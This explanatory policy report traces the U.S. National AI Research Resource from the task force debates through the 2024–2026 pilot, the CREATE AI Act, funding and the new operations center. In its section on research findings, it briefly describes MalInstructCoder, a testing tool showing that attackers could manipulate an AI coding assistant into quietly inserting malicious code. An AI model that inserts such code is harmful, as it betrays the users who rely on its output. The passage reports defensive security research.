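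The two groups were not surprised that the commission had favored the idea. They called the commission "a very conflicted body" because its members included technology executives. They urged the task force to recommend against shared infrastructure and to support scholarships, research on the social effects of AI, and forums where the people most harmed by AI systems could influence the design of those systems. Sarah Myers West of AI Now, who signed the response, was still skeptical after the pilot opened, as she explained in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024).

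The commission preferred renting computing to building it, and several commissioners worked for companies that rent it out. This conflict of interest is a good reason to check the case for renting, but it does not show that the case is wrong. John Etchemendy of Stanford, who was not on the commission, made the same case, telling the journal *Science* that a public supercomputer center "would be obsolete within a few years."

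Etchemendy's own institute then commissioned a study that came to a different conclusion. In its October 2021 blueprint, Stanford HAI compared building public computers with buying commercial services. Renting is quicker to start and easier to expand, and many AI researchers already know the companies' software. Owning is cheaper if the machines are busy nearly all the time. The blueprint cites several comparisons:

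- At Purdue University, five years of computing on the university's own cluster cost between about a third and a fifth as much as on the three largest commercial clouds.
- Indiana University put the cost of its supercomputer at $10.1 million, against $24.9 million for a three-year reservation with Amazon.
- Virginia Tech estimated $15.5 million over five years for its own machines and $136.3 million for the same work at Amazon.
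- Compute Canada, which serves researchers across that country, found in 2016 that commercial clouds would cost 4 to 10 times as much as its own systems.

All four institutions ran their own machines and had some reason to defend them. The size of the gap also depends on how busy the machines are and what discounts a large buyer can negotiate. But the estimates all point the same way, and Stanford HAI had little reason to favor this result, since it received money and cloud computing from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. It recommended paying for commercial computing at first, to launch quickly, and testing publicly owned machines for the long run.

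This partly answers the objection, because the government had paid for supercomputers at universities and national laboratories for years and so had an alternative to the cloud companies, at least after the first few years. But researchers using public machines would still depend on industry. The machines would run on companies' chips, and companies also developed TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two most popular free software packages for AI research.

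The remaining disagreement is about whether the government should help more people do AI research that needs this much computing. AI Now and Data & Society doubted that it should, and wanted more support for lawyers, historians and community groups who study AI without large computers. Stanford HAI replied that academics need computing to examine large AI systems for bias and other harms. It conceded that a national resource would not stop power from concentrating in the technology industry, which it said was a matter for separate policies such as antitrust law. An opinion piece in The Hill by Stanford researchers and their co-authors described free-market critics who thought the government was doing too much and wanted to leave the task to companies, which could give academics cloud credits.

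The task force chose a mixed system, as Stanford HAI had recommended, but did not specify how much of the computing should be public, which would depend on who won the funding competitions. A cap would have limited any single award to about a quarter of a funding round, but there was no limit on the combined share that cloud companies could win. Russell Wald, who co-wrote the blueprint, told Stanford HAI that he would have liked more detail on the types of computing, since federal machines in continuous use could be seven times cheaper than subsidized cloud credits.

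The balance would also determine how much research the budget could support. The members had based their estimate on the cost of existing research computing. At full capacity, their plan allowed at most about $2.70 an hour for a four-GPU machine. If the cloud companies charged several times what public machines cost, each dollar spent with them would buy only a fraction of the hours the task force had promised.

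## The pilot and the operations center, 2024 to 2026

Congress did not appropriate the $2.6 billion. The NAIRR began with President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023, which directed NSF to run a pilot of the kind the task force had suggested as a first step. Because an executive order cannot appropriate money, NSF had to assemble the pilot from systems it already funded and contributions from other agencies and companies. The pilot opened in January 2024.

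### Existing machines and donated computing

NSF mostly contributed supercomputers and user support that it was already paying for. By September 2025, 14 other agencies and 28 companies and nonprofit organizations had joined the pilot, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). They contributed in kind, with computing time, data sets, AI models, software licenses, classroom tools and expert help. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* lists Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies.

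According to NSF, the cloud computing company Voltage Park gave one million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, equivalent to about 114 chips running continuously for a year. The task force counted hours on machines with four chips each, so by its measure the gift comes to 250,000 hours, about half a percent of the 48 million the task force wanted in the first year. An H100 is faster than most of the chips in use when the task force made its estimate, so the true share is larger but still small.

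Donations kept the pilot cheap. They also partly address the AI Now Institute's objection that a NAIRR would pass public money to the largest technology companies, but not its worry that researchers would come to depend on those companies' products. Relying on donations also means NSF can't plan far ahead, because each company decides what to give and can stop giving.

Researchers and teachers apply through the pilot's web portal. NSF and the Department of Energy chose the first 35 projects together, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSF, DOE Announce Selection of 35 National AI Research Resource Pilot Projects*. Because the partners contribute in kind, a successful team gets time on a particular machine or access to a provider's cloud, models or data, rather than a research grant. For example, a project at Northeastern University uses DeltaAI, a computing cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing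 Applications. A team at Cornell University received a "startup" allocation, which is similar to the small first award in the task force's design.

### Who has used it

The published totals do not all count the same thing. On the same day in September 2026, NSF reported over 800 research projects, and *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, a San Diego Supercomputer Center announcement (Bruch, 2026), reported about 900 research teams and educators.

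| Period | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| First 18 months | Over 400 | Research teams and educators, in 48 states |
| First two years | More than 600, plus 6,000 students | Research teams, in all 50 states, Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico |
| Launch to September 2026 | Over 800 | Research projects |
| First two and a half years | About 900 | Research teams and educators, in all 50 states |

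The extra hundred in the San Diego figure are probably teachers who used the pilot for their classes. The gap is not an exact count of them, though, because both totals are rounded and NSF has used "teams" and "projects" interchangeably for the same total of 600. The first and last rows use the same unit and show that the pilot roughly doubled in the year to mid-2026.

The pilot is still far smaller than the service the task force designed, which would have had room for 25,000 to 50,000 people when it opened. Even if each of the pilot's 900 teams had ten people, it would have served 9,000 people over two and a half years.

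These counts also do not show how much of the demand the pilot met. Measuring that would require the number of requests that reviewers refused or cut and the total computing that the partners delivered, and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* gives neither. NSF says the pilot has demonstrated demand. The growth in users supports this, but only weakly, because free computing would be expected to attract users.

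### What the research found

Two of the five projects described in NSF's two-year account apply AI to other fields. Researchers at the AI Institute for Resilient Agriculture are training a model to identify insects, weeds and plant diseases, using more than 134 million images paired with text. A team at UC San Diego is developing a model that predicts how a plan for internal radiation treatment of cervical cancer would affect organs near the tumor.

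The other three study AI systems themselves, the kind of research the commission had most wanted to support. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built MalInstructCoder, a tool to test whether an attacker could manipulate an AI coding assistant into inserting hidden malicious code while its output looked normal. They found that such attacks on the assistant are a real risk, separate from the familiar risk of attacks on the finished software.

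The Cornell team built KnotGym, a simulated 3D environment in which an AI model looks at images of a rope and tries to untie a knot, tie one, or turn one knot into another. The researchers trained and tested several kinds of AI on it. The systems did well at untying simple knots but did worse as the knots became more complex. The team presented the work at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences.

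The Northeastern project, the National Deep Inference Fabric, is for interpretability research. NSF says it will let researchers around the country examine the internal computations of large language models, which they cannot do through an ordinary chat interface. NSF reports no findings from it yet.

These are respectable projects, but they do not establish that the pilot improved American AI research. NSF chose them as highlights and does not say what these teams would have done without the pilot. Cornell might have run its rope simulations on its own computers, perhaps more slowly or with fewer models. NSF says that for many teams the research would otherwise have been "difficult or impossible", but research that was only difficult might still have been done without the pilot.

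NSF planned an evaluation for FY2026, using methods that included interviews and document review. It would cover a single priority area and examine either what the pilot had taught NSF about designing the full NAIRR or what early results had come from the work the pilot supported. This could produce useful lessons, but it would not measure the pilot's effect. A more convincing study would compare teams that narrowly won an allocation with teams that narrowly missed one, and track what both groups published over the next few years.

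### The CREATE AI Act

NSF had planned to finish the pilot in January 2026, but in 2025 President Trump revoked the order behind it. An NSF spokesman told FedScoop that year that the pilot was still running. It no longer had a presidential order to protect it, and it had no law of its own.

The Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act (CREATE AI Act) would establish the National AI Research Resource in law. Senators first introduced it in 2023 as S. 2714. Martin Heinrich, one of its leaders, had co-sponsored the 2020 Senate bill for the task force. An earlier version of the act passed the Senate Commerce Committee but did not become law.

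Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced the House version in March 2025. The Computing Research Association's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) warned that the bill faced new obstacles under the Trump administration. Heinrich and three other senators, two of them Republicans, reintroduced the Senate version on April 29, 2026, according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*. On June 25, the House Science Committee approved an amended version of the bill 29 to 0. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) showed no further action by early September.

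The unanimous vote partly reflected how little the bill would commit Congress to. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), the text that went to the committee, would require NSF to establish the NAIRR only if NSF's director determines that the pilot "is successful". It sets no test for success and leaves the judgment to the agency that ran the pilot. It identifies the pilot by citing Biden's order, which was no longer in force.

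The text also doesn't specify an amount of funding. Other agencies could contribute computing or funds "as practicable and appropriate", and NSF would seek donations from companies and universities. NSF could charge fees as long as it kept a free tier, whose size would depend on appropriations. A small appropriation could therefore mean a small free tier and charges for everything beyond it, an outcome the task force had wanted to avoid.

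If the bill were enacted, a president could not revoke the NAIRR by order, and supporters could cite the law when they asked for money each year. NSF was already using most of the bill's other powers.

### What the $35 million buys

The Trump administration kept the NAIRR but revoked the order that created the pilot. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, a list of policies for keeping the country's lead in AI, recommended a "lean and sustainable" organization to run the resource. On September 2, 2025, NSF asked for proposals to set up such an organization.

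NSF's goals for the NAIRR had changed a little by then. The task force had wanted to increase the diversity of talent in AI, while NSF wanted to "expand the AI workforce". The task force's goal of trustworthy AI had become "AI interpretability, security, and trust". The goals of speeding up research and adding capacity were almost unchanged.

On September 1, 2026, NSF announced the NAIRR Operations Center. The San Diego Supercomputer Center at UC San Diego will lead it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), on an award of $35 million over five years. The money pays for staff, software and services. The center will build a single national portal, coordinate the resource providers, connect data sets and models to the computing, and train and support users. It will also set up a forum where users can say what they need. Separately funded teams have been doing much of the pilot's daily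 work, and the center will take over suitable parts of it.

In its call for proposals, NSF barred the operations center from using the award to acquire or operate the computers researchers use, although the center may run minor supporting hardware. NSF also barred the center from holding competitions to select and fund new resources.

The second restriction avoids a conflict of interest. TACC will help operate the NAIRR and will also run NSF's new Leadership-Class Computing Facility, which TACC's director, Dan Stanzione, expects to provide computing for NAIRR users. If the operations center could award money for new machines, TACC would have a say in a competition it might want to enter. The task force's design had also kept the operator from making those awards.

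NSF will review the NAIRR operations center's performance after 24 months and can renew the award for another five years, but funding throughout depends on NSF's priorities and congressional appropriations. Government Executive's description of the NAIRR as becoming a permanent part of NSF's infrastructure is therefore a little too strong.

### Current funding

Congress provided $30 million for the NAIRR pilot for FY2026, according to a federal funding summary by the University of Colorado. House appropriators had proposed $25 million and Senate appropriators $30 million, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025) and *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025).

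This is the yearly amount the commission requested in 2021. It is about 7 percent of the $430 million a year the task force budgeted and about a third of 1 percent of NSF's total appropriation of $8.75 billion.

The comparison with the task force somewhat understates the NAIRR's resources, because the $30 million excludes donated computing and the government pays for many of the machines under other budget headings. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) asks for $81 million to continue building the Leadership-Class Computing Facility alone. But that facility will serve all of science and engineering, so AI researchers will get only part of it. The task force, by contrast, intended its $2.25 billion for resource providers to add capacity specifically for the NAIRR.

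In the same request, NSF said it would move the NAIRR "beyond the pilot stage" but asked for $655 million for AI as a whole, about a third less than its FY2025 plan of $965 million. If Congress agreed to that total, a larger NAIRR would have to compete with research grants for a smaller budget.

### Regional hubs and the Genesis Mission

NSF's other recent program for AI computing also doesn't pay for hardware. On July 31, 2026, NSF published *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), a call for groups of universities to share computing within a state or region. About $100 million is available for up to 10 hubs at first, with most awards between $4 million and $12 million over five years. NSF will pay for coordination, technical staff, and training for teachers and researchers, but the hubs must raise the money for computers,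 cloud services, data, and software from states, universities, companies, and philanthropists.

The hubs are linked to the NAIRR mostly by an expectation that they will cooperate with it. Each hub must explain how it will share resources and lessons with the NAIRR, and NSF encourages hubs to connect to it so they can use outside capacity when their own runs short. The first proposals were due on November 4, 2026, so the hubs had added nothing to the NAIRR's capacity by then.

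Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, argued that regional partners could together pay for computing on a scale that "no federal program" could achieve alone. The argument has some merit, since $12 million would not buy a large AI cluster, and a state that pays for its own machines has a reason to keep them busy. The weakness is that applicants must show that they already have the computing or are acquiring it, which is easy only for a region with rich universities and willing donors. NSF offers planning grants to the others and wants the hubs to include small institutions and community colleges. But a planning grant does not pay for computers, and some of the researchers who most need the NAIRR work in places where nobody else will pay for computing either.

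The Genesis Mission is a federal effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy has the main role. Ashley Atkins, deputy director of the operations center, told Bruch that the center supports the mission by giving researchers a route to computing, data and training. NSF says the hubs support it too. Neither announcement commits Genesis money or Energy Department computers to the NAIRR. The department takes part in the NAIRR separately and helped select the pilot's first projects.

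Genesis could still affect who gets to use the NAIRR. The mission and the hubs are mainly about using AI to do science, while the commission was at least as concerned with research on AI itself. The NAIRR's stated goals include both kinds of research. If later funding follows the Genesis priorities, biologists and physicists who use AI may get a larger share of the computing, leaving less for people who study how AI models work or fail.

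### The task force's design and what exists

| Part | Task force's design, 2023 | In place by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of agencies, with an office at NSF | Both exist |
| Operator | An independent organization, with $370 million over six years | The operations center, with $35 million over five years |
| Computing and data | $2.25 billion for resource providers, with new competitions every two years | Existing federal systems and donations |
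| Access | One portal for all resources | A pilot portal, with a unified one to come |
| Confidential data | A secure zone with standard checks on projects, people and results | Demonstration projects |
| Evaluation | $30 million for reviews by an outside body | An evaluation planned by NSF, and NSF's review of the center after 24 months |

NSF has followed the task force most closely on organization. It leads the resource with other agencies, an outside body runs it, and many owners supply the machines. The task force wanted to select an operator first, but the pilot had users for more than two years before it had a permanent operator. This let NSF learn from real projects before it settled the details, but it also meant that several separate teams had to run the service.

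The center's budget of $7 million a year is about a ninth of what the task force wanted for the operator. Some of that difference is reasonable, because the NAIRR has far fewer users than the task force planned for and other teams still do part of the work. The same budget would be tight for a service with tens of thousands of users.

The largest gap is in computing. The task force had budgeted for regular replacement of aging machines, but NSF's funding for the operations center and the hubs does not cover research machines. The NAIRR will depend on other federal programs, states and donors to replace the current machines as they age.
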